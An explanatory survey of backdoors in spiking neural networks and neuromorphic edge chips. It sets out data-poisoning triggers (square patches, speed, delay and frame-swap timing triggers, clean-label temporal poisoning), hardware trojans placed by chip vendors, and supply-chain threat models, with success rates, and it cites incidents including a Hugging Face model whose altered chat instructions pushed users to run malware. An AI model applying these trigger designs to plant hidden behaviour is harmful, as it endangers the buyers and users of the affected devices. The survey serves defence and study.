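# Backdoors in neuromorphic and edge AI hardware: how they enter through data, training, conversion and chips, and what safeguards exist

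## How spiking networks and neuromorphic chips work, and what a backdoor is

A spiking neural network (SNN) is a neural network whose units communicate over time by brief all-or-nothing pulses, or spikes. A neuromorphic chip is a processor that runs such networks and works mostly when spikes arrive. Engineers use both in edge devices such as wearables, smoke detectors, motor monitors and drones, which run a model next to the sensor with little power and memory. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model or chip before delivery and that stays hidden until a particular input pattern or condition, called the trigger, appears. A gesture sensor with a backdoor could read every gesture correctly for years, then read "stop" as "go" whenever a nearby lamp flickers in a certain rhythm.

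Researchers first studied backdoors in ordinary image classifiers and turned to spiking networks late. When Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) tested four kinds of trigger on spiking networks in *Sneaky Spikes*, they could cite only one earlier study of backdoors in such networks, a 2022 conference poster of their own.

### Why some edge devices use spikes

In a conventional network, nearly every unit computes a number for every input, even if nothing in the scene has changed, and the processor keeps moving data between memory and arithmetic circuits. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) notes that this traffic uses a lot of energy, and many neuromorphic designs reduce it by computing where the data are stored. Spiking neurons also save energy because they are idle most of the time, becoming active only when a spike reaches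 them. *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems* (Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues, 2025) lists this first among the hardware's advantages. Energy use therefore roughly follows the number of synaptic operations (one spike reaching one connection).

How much energy this saves depends heavily on the task. Abad and colleagues cite a comparison in which a spiking network's computation was at best 12.2 times as energy-efficient as that of a conventional network with a similar number of parameters. A network that fires constantly loses most of the benefit. *A Low Power, Fully Event-Based Gesture Recognition System* (Amir, Taba and colleagues, 2017) describes a gesture recogniser that ran on IBM's TrueNorth chip at under 200 milliwatts. It detected the start of a gesture in 105 milliseconds and classified 96.5% of new recordings correctly.

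### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most of the spiking networks in security research use one simple model of a neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The neuron holds a running total, its membrane potential V. At each time step a part of the old total leaks away and new input comes in. When the total reaches the firing threshold, the neuron emits a spike, and the threshold value comes off the total at the next step. Miah, Vu and Bi (2026), in *T-Backdoor*, write it in this form:

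V[t] = a × V[t−1] + weighted input − threshold × previous spike

Here a is the fraction of the old potential that remains after each step. The weighted input is the sum of the arriving spikes, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. The previous spike is 1 if the neuron fired one step earlier and 0 otherwise.

A neuron with a = 0.5 starts from zero and receives a steady weighted input of 0.6 per step. With a threshold of 1.0, its potential rises to 0.6, then 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, then 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, so it first spikes at step 3. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 moves the first spike to step 2.

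| Step | V, threshold 1.0 | Spike | V, threshold 0.8 | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | no | 0.6 | no |
| 2 | 0.9 | no | 0.9 | yes |
| 3 | 1.05 | yes | 0.25 | no |
| 4 | 0.125 | no | 0.725 | no |
| 5 | 0.6625 | no | 0.9625 | yes |

With identical weights, the first neuron fires three times in the first twelve steps and the second fires four times. Raising the threshold to 1.2 or more, again without changing the weights, would stop the neuron from ever firing, because a steady input of 0.6 can never bring the potential up to 1.2.

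The threshold is a single number separate from the weights, but it strongly affects accuracy. In *BadSNN*, Miah, Vu and Bi (2026) trained a 19-layer spiking image classifier with a threshold of 1 and tested it at other values. Accuracy fell sharply as the threshold moved away from 1. They also observe that the model's provider usually fixes settings like the threshold, and that people who inspect a model check these settings less closely than the rest of it.

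How often a neuron fires also depends on its reset rule. In *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a spike returns the potential to a fixed resting value. If the neuron with threshold 1.0 returned to zero after each spike, and everything else stayed the same, it would fire every third step instead of every fourth. In a whole network, each class has its own output neuron, and the network's answer is the class whose neuron fires most often over the run.

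### Event cameras and the benchmark recordings

Spiking networks need input that unfolds over time, and the most common source is the event camera, or dynamic vision sensor (DVS). An ordinary camera takes whole pictures at a fixed rate, while each pixel in an event camera works independently and outputs an event only when its brightness changes. An event consists of four values (x, y, time, polarity), which give the pixel's position, the moment of the change, and +1 for brighter or −1 for darker. According to *Event-Based Vision in Space* (2026), a pixel emits an event when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by a set contrast threshold C since that pixel's last event. The logarithm makes the sensor respond to relative change. If C were 0.2 (in natural logarithms), a rise of about 22% would produce an event in both a dim room and sunlight.

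Event cameras record timing to within about a microsecond. *Event-based Vision* (2019), a standard survey, reports that they can handle a brightness range of 140 decibels (ten million to one), compared with 60 decibels (a thousand to one) for conventional cameras.

For most networks, software first groups the raw stream of events into frames. *BIDL*, a software framework for brain-inspired networks, documents the usual procedure. A window slides along the recording, and the events inside it go into a grid the size of the sensor, with one layer for brightening and one for darkening. Cells without events stay at zero. Each window produces one frame. Abad and colleagues use 16 frames per recording, and in their data a pixel in a frame has only four possible states: no event, brighter, darker, or both. Grouping events this way loses their order within each frame, which covers about 19 milliseconds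 if a 300-millisecond recording is cut into 16 equal frames.

Most of the attack results come from tests on four public datasets. The accuracies below are for baseline networks that Abad and colleagues trained without a backdoor.

| Dataset | Content | Pixels | Recordings | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 34 × 34 | 70,000 | 99.4% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 128 × 128 | 10,000 | 68.3% |
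| DVS128 Gesture | hand gestures, 11 classes | 128 × 128 | 1,464 | 92.5% |
| N-Caltech101 | objects, 101 classes | up to 240 × 180 | 8,709 | 75.5% |

(Abad and colleagues give 8,709 as the size of the N-Caltech101 training set alone, with 823 test recordings on top. The dataset's makers count 8,709 images in all.)

Only DVS128 Gesture shows real movement, with 29 people making gestures under three kinds of lighting. The other three started as still photographs or scanned digits. Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues (2015), in *Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*, showed each image on a monitor and swivelled the sensor in front of it in three quick movements of 100 milliseconds each. An average N-MNIST recording holds about 4,170 events of 40 bits each, or about 21 kilobytes. They moved the sensor because an earlier dataset, which moved the digits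 across the screen, had picked up the monitor's 75-hertz refresh rate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *CIFAR10-DVS*, went back to moving the image because they considered moving objects closer to practical use.

*Is Neuromorphic MNIST neuromorphic?* (2018) examines how much the time dimension adds to the recordings in N-MNIST and N-Caltech101. Results on such datasets may not carry over fully to a camera on a moving car. Researchers still use them, partly so they can compare their results with earlier work. *SE-SNN* (2026), for example, tests on CIFAR10-DVS.

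### Three ways to obtain a spiking network

Developers normally train a neural network by gradient descent. They compute how the error would change if each weight moved a little, then adjust the weights to reduce it. This doesn't work directly with spikes, because the output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Its slope is therefore zero or undefined and gives no direction for adjusting the weights. With surrogate gradients, the network still runs with real spikes, but the training software replaces the jump with a smooth curve when it works backwards through the network, so standard training methods work. Abad and colleagues chose this method because it gives better accuracy, and the other attack studies on event data mostly do the same.

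Local learning uses no global error signal. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the best-known rule, a connection from neuron A to neuron B grows stronger if A fires shortly before B, and weaker if A fires shortly after. Each change depends only on the activity of the two connected neurons, which makes the rule well suited to learning on the chip itself.

The third route is conversion. A developer trains a conventional network with standard tools, and software then translates it into a spiking one, typically so that each neuron's firing rate represents the continuous number the original unit produced. The neuron in the worked example, which fires every fourth step, would represent 0.25. Thresholds have to be set so that the firing rates match the original outputs, and the network's numbers are often quantized, meaning stored at lower precision, before they are loaded onto the device.

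Backdoor attacks work mainly on the training process, and Li and colleagues note that training with surrogate gradients looks much like training a conventional network. Attackers could therefore reuse methods they already had. Conversion also leaves room for those methods because it starts from a conventional network, and it adds a step in which the network's behaviour can change.

### Neuromorphic chips in late 2026

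Neuromorphic chips are on sale, though the market is small. IEEE Spectrum wrote in 2025 that the technology had not found widespread use.

BrainChip (2026) announced on June 30 that its AKD1500 was commercially available and that the first production shipments were under way. The company's shop page for the *Akida AKD1500 Edge AI Co-Processor* lists a typical power draw of 250 milliwatts and advertises on-chip learning. According to BrainChip's *AKD1500 Neuromorphic Processor System Hardware Data Sheet* (2026), the chip has 32 neural processing units and a converter that turns image data into events. Its inner layers pass values of one, two or four bits, so the chip is event-based but not limited to on-or-off spikes. A host interface loads the weights and configuration from outside the chip, and both can be stored in external flash memory. BrainChip also supplies the software that converts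 conventional models and compiles them for the chip.

Innatera, a Dutch company, launched its Pulsar microcontroller in May 2025. Innatera's *Pulsar* page advertises responses in under a millisecond at microwatt power levels, and the development kit lets customers build spiking networks or port existing TensorFlow and PyTorch models. Innatera's *Redefining the Cutting Edge* (2025) lists partners' devices that use the chip, including a motor monitor that reads vibrations with a spiking network and a smoke detector that also senses whether people are present. The German research institute Fraunhofer IIS offers *SENNA*, an accelerator design that customers can build into their own chips, and will arrange small production runs.

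Intel's neuromorphic chips remain research hardware. Intel's *Beyond Today's AI* describes Loihi as a research chip with 130,000 neurons, available in systems for the research community. The company's largest such system, Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons across 1,152 second-generation Loihi chips. According to Intel, it draws up to 2,600 watts, which is far too much for a wearable device.

### What a backdoor is, and why a good test score does not rule one out

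The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training examples and changes their labels to one the attacker has chosen, called the target label. Training then minimises the error on clean and altered examples together. Because ordinary inputs do not contain the trigger, the network can learn to give the target label when the trigger is present with little loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attack in *BadSNN* instead leaves the examples and labels alone and changes the neurons' settings during training.

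Three numbers describe an attack of this kind. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. For example, altering 600 of N-MNIST's 60,000 training recordings gives a rate of 1%. Some authors divide by the number of clean examples instead, which makes little difference at low rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy, and usually a low poisoning rate.

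If some of the triggered test inputs already belong to the target class, even a model without a backdoor will appear to have an attack success rate above zero, around 10% with ten equally common classes.

Suppose a buyer tests a digit-recognition model on the 10,000 test recordings of N-MNIST. A model without a backdoor gets 9,940 right, or 99.4%, and a model with one gets 9,930 right, or 99.3%. The buyer normally sees only one of the two and has no reason to send back a model that scores 99.3%. But if an attacker adds the trigger to 1,000 recordings of the digits 1 to 9, the backdoored model classifies 990 of them as "0", an attack success rate of 99%. The buyer's test could not have revealed this because none of its recordings contained the trigger. Even if ten had contained it by accident and the model had got them all wrong, the score would have dropped by 0.1 percentage points.

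These figures are invented but plausible. Abad and colleagues consider such a client, who supplies a training dataset and checks the finished model on held-out data. On N-MNIST, some of their attacks reached a 100% success rate with no loss of clean accuracy. Backdoors are even easier to hide on harder tasks. A clean CIFAR10-DVS network already misclassifies about three recordings in ten, so a client could easily attribute a drop of one or two percentage points to an unlucky training run.

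Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small amount of added noise, often too faint to notice, that changes the model's answer. To create an adversarial example, an attacker studies the finished model, or one like it, for weaknesses left by ordinary training, and does not need to tamper with the model's data, training or chip. A backdoor is a weakness that someone deliberately adds before delivery, knowing in advance what will trigger it. *BadSNN* combines the two methods by planting a backdoor during training and then using adversarial noise to work out a less visible trigger for it.

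The distinction matters when a vendor or a paper describes spiking networks as robust, because a network could resist adversarial attacks very well and still carry a backdoor. Spyrou and colleagues compared spiking and conventional networks under standard adversarial attacks, and their results suggest that spiking networks may be more secure. Even if that holds up, it applies only to noise added to the inputs of an honestly trained model.

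## Why buyers of low-power AI depend on suppliers they cannot easily check

To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data, the training process, the conversion software or the chip. A company that buys low-power AI usually controls few of these. For example, a maker of factory machinery might want a battery-powered sensor that recognises a handful of gestures, including "stop" and "go". It could buy most of the parts. *Speck* (Richter, Xing and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip that combines a 128 × 128 event camera with a spiking network of up to nine convolutional layers. The chip drew about 0.6 milliwatts while recognising digits, not counting its input and output circuits, and its makers have also shown it recognising gestures. SynSense, a company with offices in Zurich and Chengdu, designed the chip, and another firm, iniVation, supplied the pixel design. SynSense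 also provides the software for training networks and loading them onto the chip.

### One gesture sensor, from recording to field use

The machinery maker first needs recordings of people gesturing in front of an event camera. It can make its own, pay a contractor or download the DVS128 Gesture dataset. Anyone who records, labels or hosts the files can poison them. The buyer has a good chance of catching changed labels, because people recognise gestures easily. One employee could probably replay all 1,464 recordings in DVS128 Gesture in a day and notice a "stop" labelled as "go". This check only helps if the buyer receives the files used in training, and it misses attacks that leave the labels correct.

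Whoever runs the training can poison a private copy of the data while the buyer's copy stays clean, or change settings such as the firing threshold. The buyer receives a file of weights and settings that it can read and test.

The chip vendor's software then quantizes the network and assigns its neurons to places on the chip. Speck accepts recorded events as well as input from its own camera, so the buyer can run the same recordings through the network before and after this step. But a difference between the two results doesn't prove that someone tampered with the network, because conversion changes some answers even without tampering. Richter and colleagues converted a conventional digit recogniser into a spiking network that averaged 94.2% accuracy on a PC and 86.2% on the chip, which is about 800 extra errors over the 10,000 test recordings of N-MNIST. A network that they trained directly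 with spikes lost only 0.8 percentage points.

Several firms are involved in making the chip itself. BrainChip designs the AKD1500, for example, and GlobalFoundries manufactures it. In general, anyone with access to a chip's design or layout could add a circuit that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal. The buyer can measure the chip's power use and behaviour, but opening it to examine the circuits is slow, expensive and destroys the chip.

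| Stage | Who has control | What they could alter | What the buyer can still inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Whoever records, labels or hosts the files | Events and labels | Each recording and its label, if the supplier hands over the files |
| Training | The contractor or model provider | Private copies of the data, weights, firing thresholds | Weights and settings; accuracy on held-back recordings |
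| Conversion | The chip vendor, through its software | Numerical precision, thresholds, placement of neurons on the chip | Answers before and after conversion, on the same recordings |
| Chip | The designers, their suppliers and the factory | Circuits | Power use, timing and behaviour; the circuits only by destroying a sample |
| Field use | Installers, whoever issues updates, passers-by | Stored weights and software; the scene in front of the sensor | Update signatures, returned units, and logs if the device keeps any |

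Many buyers would skip most of this and order a finished sensor module. One supplier is then responsible for everything in the first four rows, and the main test buyers can still do is to make gestures in front of the device.

### Four threat models

A threat model sets out who is dishonest, what they can access and what the victim can check. In the one that Abad and colleagues use, the machinery maker would have good recordings but lack the graphics processors to train on them. It would send its data and network design to a cloud service, which would see everything, and could only test the model that came back. This client is still fairly well placed, because it has clean data and, if it grew suspicious, could pay a second firm to train the same network and then compare the two models.

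Li and colleagues assume a much weaker buyer. The provider gathers the data, trains the network and hands over only the weights. The buyer can't collect enough labelled event data, has neither a neuromorphic chip nor a computer powerful enough for training, and has no clean model for comparison. A method for detecting backdoors therefore has to work from the weights alone, all of which the buyer can read. Li and colleagues chose these restrictions because a defence that works for such a buyer should also work for a better-equipped one. For repairing a model, they allow a small set of unlabelled recordings.

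In both cases the backdoor is in the model, where a thorough enough inspection might find it. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that puts the malicious part in the chip instead. In this attack, one vendor sells the chip, cloud training and the compiler (software that maps a trained network onto the chip's circuits) as a package. While designing the chip, the vendor hides a circuit at one hardware neuron. During training, it finds a neuron in the client's network that would do serious damage if it fired nonstop, and works out an input that will trigger the hidden circuit. The compiler then maps that neuron to the altered hardware neuron.

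This client has the model, the data and the chip, but the model is clean, so inspecting its weights would not reveal the backdoor. A detailed description of the chip's logic, or a second chip known to be clean, would help the client look for the backdoor circuit, but it has neither. The attack depends on the vendor seeing the trained model, so a client could make it harder by training elsewhere and running the compiler on its own offline computer.

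*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between the model and the chip, for conventional networks on custom low-power chips. The buyer downloads a model from a public repository or trains one, then sends it to a hardware company that builds it into a device. Even if the buyer trained the model honestly, the company can adjust a few weights to work with a circuit it has added. Amgain and colleagues say that checking the weights afterwards is practically impossible, because the chip may store them internally or load them only while it runs. The buyer can still test the whole device, but doesn't know what triggers the backdoor.

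For small devices, a shortage of computing power is the least convincing of these assumptions. The digit recogniser on Speck has about 9,300 parameters, and a company could train a network of that size on one ordinary graphics card. Larger networks need more computing power, but a lack of data or expertise is a more likely reason to use an outside supplier. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) write in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* that spiking networks remain difficult to train and program, and that the software tools are less mature than those for conventional deep learning.

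### Constraints of spiking systems and of edge devices generally

Some of this dependence is particular to spiking systems. Testing an event-based gesture model takes an event camera, whereas buyers of an ordinary camera-based model could film test videos on a phone and compare products from several suppliers. The main public dataset of event-based gestures is also small. Most neuromorphic chips can't train networks, so developers train on conventional hardware and then rely on the chip vendor's tools to move the trained network onto the chip. Switching vendors means repeating that work with different tools, and buyers may have to do this anyway if their chip is discontinued. Katti and colleagues list TrueNorth, the chip that ran IBM's gesture recogniser, as having reached the end of its life.

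Tools for inspecting models are also less developed. Many backdoor defences for conventional networks examine continuous outputs, which spiking neurons don't have, and expect one image instead of a sequence of frames. When Li and colleagues published their defence in 2025, they knew of no other built specifically for spiking networks. In September 2026, Miah and colleagues described backdoors in such networks as largely underexplored and reported an attack that remained effective against seven existing defences.

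Other constraints apply to all edge AI. In March 2026 BrainChip announced that Neuromorphyx had selected the AKD1500 for evaluation and integration in a sensing device that can use an event camera. The companies want the device to run for several years on a single battery, possibly in networks of tens of thousands of units. *Heterogeneous Computing in Space* (Tapson, 2026) describes the more extreme case of spacecraft, which nobody can visit for repairs and which have little power or communication capacity to spare.

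A device that must run for a long time on one battery has little energy to spare for security checks. A 10 watt-hour battery would run a 0.6-milliwatt chip for about 23 months, and a monitor that drew another 0.3 milliwatts would cut that to about 15 months. Raptis and colleagues suggest watching for neurons that fire constantly, but the chip would need extra hardware to record its internal spikes.

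Logging is difficult for a similar reason. The AKD1500 has 1 megabyte of on-chip memory. Raw events arriving at the average rate of an N-MNIST recording, about 70 kilobytes a second, would fill that memory in about 14 seconds, even if the network took up no space. A device is therefore likely to save its answers and discard the events behind them. If the gesture sensor once read "stop" as "go", an investigator would then have no recording to search for a trigger.

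Strangers can also often reach edge devices. Someone who knows the trigger may only need to present it to the sensor, although Abad and colleagues tested triggers only in digital recordings, not in physical scenes. With more time, an attacker could open the case and rewrite the stored weights.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and manufacturers have shipped products that contain one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* describes a backdoor in more than 1.3 million set-top boxes. Google and its partners disrupted the botnet in November 2026. Google has high confidence that the manufacturer, Videostrong, built the backdoor in deliberately and sold criminals access. Videostrong exploited a gap in the security tests Google requires for such devices by loading the malicious code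 after a device's first start-up. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that investigators found the same backdoor on telehealth devices and digital signs.

The manufacturer isn't always responsible for a backdoor. *Keenadu Firmware Backdoor Infects Android Tablets via Signed OTA Updates* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the Keenadu malware entered tablets while vendors were building their firmware, the basic software that comes with a device. The infected files had valid digital signatures, and some tablets received them in an update. *Preinstalled Keenadu malware turns up on 220,000+ Android devices* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the versions that the security company Kaspersky examined stayed dormant for about two and a half months, longer than many buyers would test a sample. Kaspersky also warned that a dishonest supplier might send clean units for inspection.

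Buyers may not know who made a product. Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* reports that the security firm VulnCheck bought an $88 router under one brand and found that a different company, ZBT, had made it. The router's firmware dated from 2019 and contained two hidden remote-control programs. Slow updates can leave known problems in place for years, but an update can also introduce a new one, as happened with Keenadu.

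These cases show that suppliers do abuse their position and that inspections can miss it. But they involved ordinary malicious software, as do the known attacks through AI model files. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), reports that a scan of 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the campaign the researcher studied most closely, attackers had added a Windows program after the weights in the model file and changed the model's chat instructions so that its replies began with a command to run the program.

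Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* describes another fake repository, which told visitors to run a script that installed password-stealing software. The magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that researchers also found flaws in a popular library for loading models. The flaws let a model repository run its own code on a user's computer, and Hugging Face fixed them in May 2026.

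None of these attacks relied on behaviour that a model had learned in training, and the tools for catching them don't check for such behaviour. The scanner that iXBT describes can remove the hidden program from a file while keeping the original weights, so any backdoor trained into them would remain.

Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on deep-learning chips have not been widely reported, but they point to documented backdoors in other kinds of chip. For neuromorphic hardware, Sorrentino and colleagues found that the evidence on malicious circuits comes mainly from simulations and isolated prototypes. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because someone whose sensor misread one gesture would probably blame the lighting rather than suspect a backdoor. It also means that nobody can yet estimate how often such attacks happen.

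### How many systems are exposed

A more basic reason for doubt is that few critical systems use spiking networks. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm Yole Group that neuromorphic sensing and computing together were a $28 million market in 2024. Yole forecast a market of about $822 million in 2029, split almost equally between sensing and computing. Katti and colleagues see edge devices as the most promising use in the near term, but say that few commercial tasks suit spiking networks so far.

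People in the field expect this to change. In *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, Muir and Sheik (2025) argue that widespread adoption is now in prospect after several false starts. Sheik was one of the SynSense engineers who developed Speck, so he has had a commercial interest in that adoption. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Tobi Delbruck, who leads research on neuromorphic sensors at ETH Zurich, predicts that mass-produced phones, wearables and robots will increasingly use neuromorphic sparse computing over the next few years. These devices would not necessarily run spiking networks, since conventional chips can also save energy by skipping inactive units.

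For now, a typical buyer of edge AI is much more likely to encounter malicious firmware than a backdoored spiking network. Videostrong's customers and Keenadu's operators made money largely from advertising fraud, which requires huge numbers of ordinary internet-connected devices. A gesture sensor that can be made to misread "stop" is of little use to them. It would be more useful to an attacker with a particular target, such as a factory or a military unit, who would need only a few devices in the right places. BrainChip says the first customers to receive the AKD1500 in production volumes are using it in defence and wearables.

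## Backdoors planted through poisoned event recordings

An attacker who only supplies training data has less access than the attackers in the four threat models above. They provide recordings and labels but never see the network or control its training. In published tests, this access was enough to plant backdoors that worked on nearly every recording containing the trigger, in one case after changes to 59 of 60,000 training files. The results depend heavily on the dataset, and in most cases researchers added the trigger to files rather than showing it to a camera.

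### How a network learns its task and the trigger together

With poisoned data, the total error that training tries to minimise, called the loss, has two parts:

total loss = sum of loss(f(x), y) over clean recordings + sum of loss(f(x with trigger), target) over triggered recordings

Here f is the network, x is a recording, y is its correct label and target is the label the attacker has chosen.

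Suppose 600 of N-MNIST's 60,000 training recordings have a small square of extra events in one corner and the label "0". A network that ignored the square would classify most of the 600 as their true digits, which no longer match the labels, so its training error would be about 1%. A network that responds to the square can avoid that error. The square is also easier to learn than handwriting because it looks the same every time.

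Training on triggered recordings need not spoil the network's answers to clean ones, partly because of how weights change. In gradient descent, the adjustment to a connection's weight is proportional to the spikes that arrive through it. If the digits never reach the corner where the trigger sits, connections from that corner carry no spikes on clean recordings, so clean recordings don't change those weights and their answers don't depend on them. The triggered recordings can therefore strengthen the route from the corner to "0" without interference. Real networks don't separate clean and triggered recordings this fully, because convolutional layers reuse the same weights across the whole picture. A trigger on top of the digit also shares connections with it, so reducing the loss on triggered recordings can increase the loss on clean ones, or the reverse.

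### Squares added to the recordings

Abad and colleagues let their attacker run the training, but three of their four triggers require only altered recordings and labels, so a data supplier could use them too. (The fourth is different for every recording, and making it means training a second network alongside the first.)

The static trigger used by Abad and colleagues is a square that stays in the same place in all 16 frames. The moving trigger slides sideways by two pixels per frame. For the activity-placed trigger, which they call "smart", they divided the picture into nine regions, counted the changes in each region in the recordings they were about to poison, and put the square in the region with the most or the fewest changes. The pixels of a square can have any of the four states that occur in the frames, including "no event". They tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% and squares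 of 1% and 10% of the input size.

The table gives results for settings that Abad and colleagues selected because both the attack and the ordinary task worked well.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without attack | Static: clean accuracy | Static: attack success | Moving: clean accuracy | Moving: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 99.4% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 68.3% | 67.7% | 100% | 68.2% | 100% |
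| DVS128 Gesture | 92.5% | 92.0% | 99.3% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| N-Caltech101 | 75.5% | 76.5% | 99.4% | 76.2% | 98.5% |

A buyer would not notice these differences in clean accuracy. On N-Caltech101 the poisoned networks scored slightly higher, which is probably ordinary variation between training runs. Clean accuracy fell more in other settings, by up to 7% of its original value for moving triggers. For static triggers, the paper gives a maximum fall of 5% in one place and 10% in another. A 10% relative fall would take CIFAR10-DVS from 68.3% to about 61.5%. On N-MNIST, clean accuracy barely fell in any setting.

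On CIFAR10-DVS and DVS128 Gesture, a static square trigger could plant a backdoor at 10% of the input size but not at 1%. On CIFAR10-DVS, the larger square reached 100% attack success at a 10% poisoning rate, regardless of its position or the state of its pixels.

The effect of polarity depended mostly on contrast with the background. A square of "no event" pixels doesn't show up in an empty corner of an N-MNIST recording, but over the middle of a digit it removes part of the strokes, and attacks using it there reached up to 100% success. The square also worked in the corner of CIFAR10-DVS recordings, which have noisy backgrounds. A trigger can therefore consist of missing events, which a filter that detects only extra events would not catch.

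The attacks were least reliable on DVS128 Gesture, which has only 1,176 training recordings. The activity-placed trigger failed there, and Abad and colleagues suspect that there were too few recordings to estimate well where the activity was. Small static squares also failed at low poisoning rates. They attribute this to a 1% rate leaving only one triggered recording, but 1% of 1,176 is about 12, and one recording is a rate of about 0.1%. When they enlarged the square to 30%, a 1% rate was enough for 99% success. A small dataset thus gives some protection, but an attacker can overcome it with a more conspicuous trigger.

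A second group, Miah and colleagues, has since obtained similar results by planting the same three kinds of trigger in its own networks for comparison with a new attack. Static and moving squares succeeded 100% of the time on N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS and at least 98% of the time on N-Caltech101. The activity-placed square succeeded 93% of the time on N-Caltech101 and nearly 100% on the other two datasets. The group did not test DVS128 Gesture.

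A buyer who replays the recordings has a fair chance of seeing such squares. Abad and colleagues showed 25 people, including researchers and students, sets of four images from the gesture dataset. One image in each set contained a trigger of 10% of the input size. Participants picked out the static trigger 51% of the time, the moving one 73% and the activity-placed one 84%, while guessing would give 25%. They did badly when the square lay in the busiest part of the picture. They also knew that every set contained a trigger, whereas an employee checking a delivery might see one altered recording in a hundred, or none.

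Similar patches can affect networks that locate objects instead of classifying whole recordings. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) describes patch and noise triggers meant to disrupt the service of spiking object detectors. A patch whose events imitated those of a real object was harder to tell from natural data but had only a limited effect, because its events were too spread out in time to make many neurons fire together.

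### Triggers made only of timing

Adding a square usually changes the number of events in a recording, so software could flag the file by counting them. In *T-Backdoor*, Miah and colleagues tried to avoid this by building triggers only from frames already in the recording. The speed trigger plays the recording faster or slower by skipping or repeating frames. The delay trigger holds the first frame for a while, which pushes the later frames back and cuts off the last ones. The reordering trigger, which they call "jitter", swaps fixed pairs of frames. The attacker again relabels the altered recordings.

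The table applies their rules to an invented recording of four frames that contain 10, 20, 30 and 40 events.

| Change | Frames in the new recording | Events per frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100 |
| Half speed | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 10, 10, 20, 20 | 60 |
| Double speed | 1, 3, 4, 4 | 10, 30, 40, 40 | 120 |
| Delay of one frame | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 10, 10, 20, 30 | 70 |
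| One swap | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 30, 20, 10, 40 | 100 |

Miah and colleagues describe all three triggers as "spike-preserving", but only swapping always keeps the total number of events the same. The other two preserve it only if the frames contain similar numbers of events. This seems to have been true of their N-MNIST recordings, where a delay changed the total by about 0.1% and a change of speed by about 0.2%.

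The main tests used ten-frame recordings and a poisoning rate of 10%, on N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101. The researchers tried each trigger at five strengths: speeds from 0.1 to 2.3 times normal, delays of one to five frames, and one to five swaps. The attack success rate was close to 100% in almost every test. It was lowest, at 96% to 98%, at 1.2 times normal speed, the setting closest to normal playback. Clean accuracy did not fall on N-MNIST. On the other two datasets it usually fell by one to three percentage points, but three or more swaps lowered it by four to nine points on N-Caltech101.

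Some of these triggers are easier to notice than they sound. At a tenth of normal speed, the rule for a ten-frame recording selects the first frame ten times, producing a frozen picture that anyone who replayed the file would notice. That setting also gave the attack's best result with little poisoned data, a 100% success rate on CIFAR10-DVS with 1% of the training set altered. With the same 1% altered, a delay of one frame succeeded 76% of the time and a single swap 52%. With 5% altered, both rose to about 99% or more.

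The number of frames can also affect the attack's success rate. When Miah and colleagues divided CIFAR10-DVS recordings into 20 frames instead of 10, the success rate of a one-frame delay fell to 76%, probably because the delay was half as long.

One type of trigger can also plant several backdoors in the same network. The researchers assigned a different target label to each of five delay lengths, and the attack's average success rate was above 99% on all three datasets, though they had to poison 20% of the training data. Reordering with five targets succeeded only 58% to 68% of the time.

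Limiting the backdoor to certain classes was harder. An attacker might want the trigger to make the gesture sensor read "stop" as "go" and leave every other gesture alone. In a comparable test on CIFAR10-DVS, the trigger was supposed to affect only three of the ten classes. It succeeded on 79% to 84% of recordings from those classes, but also caused errors on 27% to 41% of triggered recordings from the other seven.

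### Poisoned recordings with correct labels

The attacks described so far all change labels, which a buyer could notice however well the trigger is hidden. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in July 2026, describes an attack that uses timing alone and leaves the labels correct. It alters only recordings that already belong to the target class, so a poisoned "0" really is a "0" and relabelling the dataset would not remove it. *T-Backdoor* appeared two months later, although it is presented as the first purely temporal backdoor framework for spiking networks.

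The poisoning changed only the time of each event and kept its pixel and polarity. Adding up all the events at each pixel over the whole recording therefore gives exactly the same picture for the clean and poisoned versions. The strongest change squeezed the entire recording into one of its 16 frames. Another moved the events into the first four frames. A third shifted every event by half the recording's length and moved those that ran past the end to the start.

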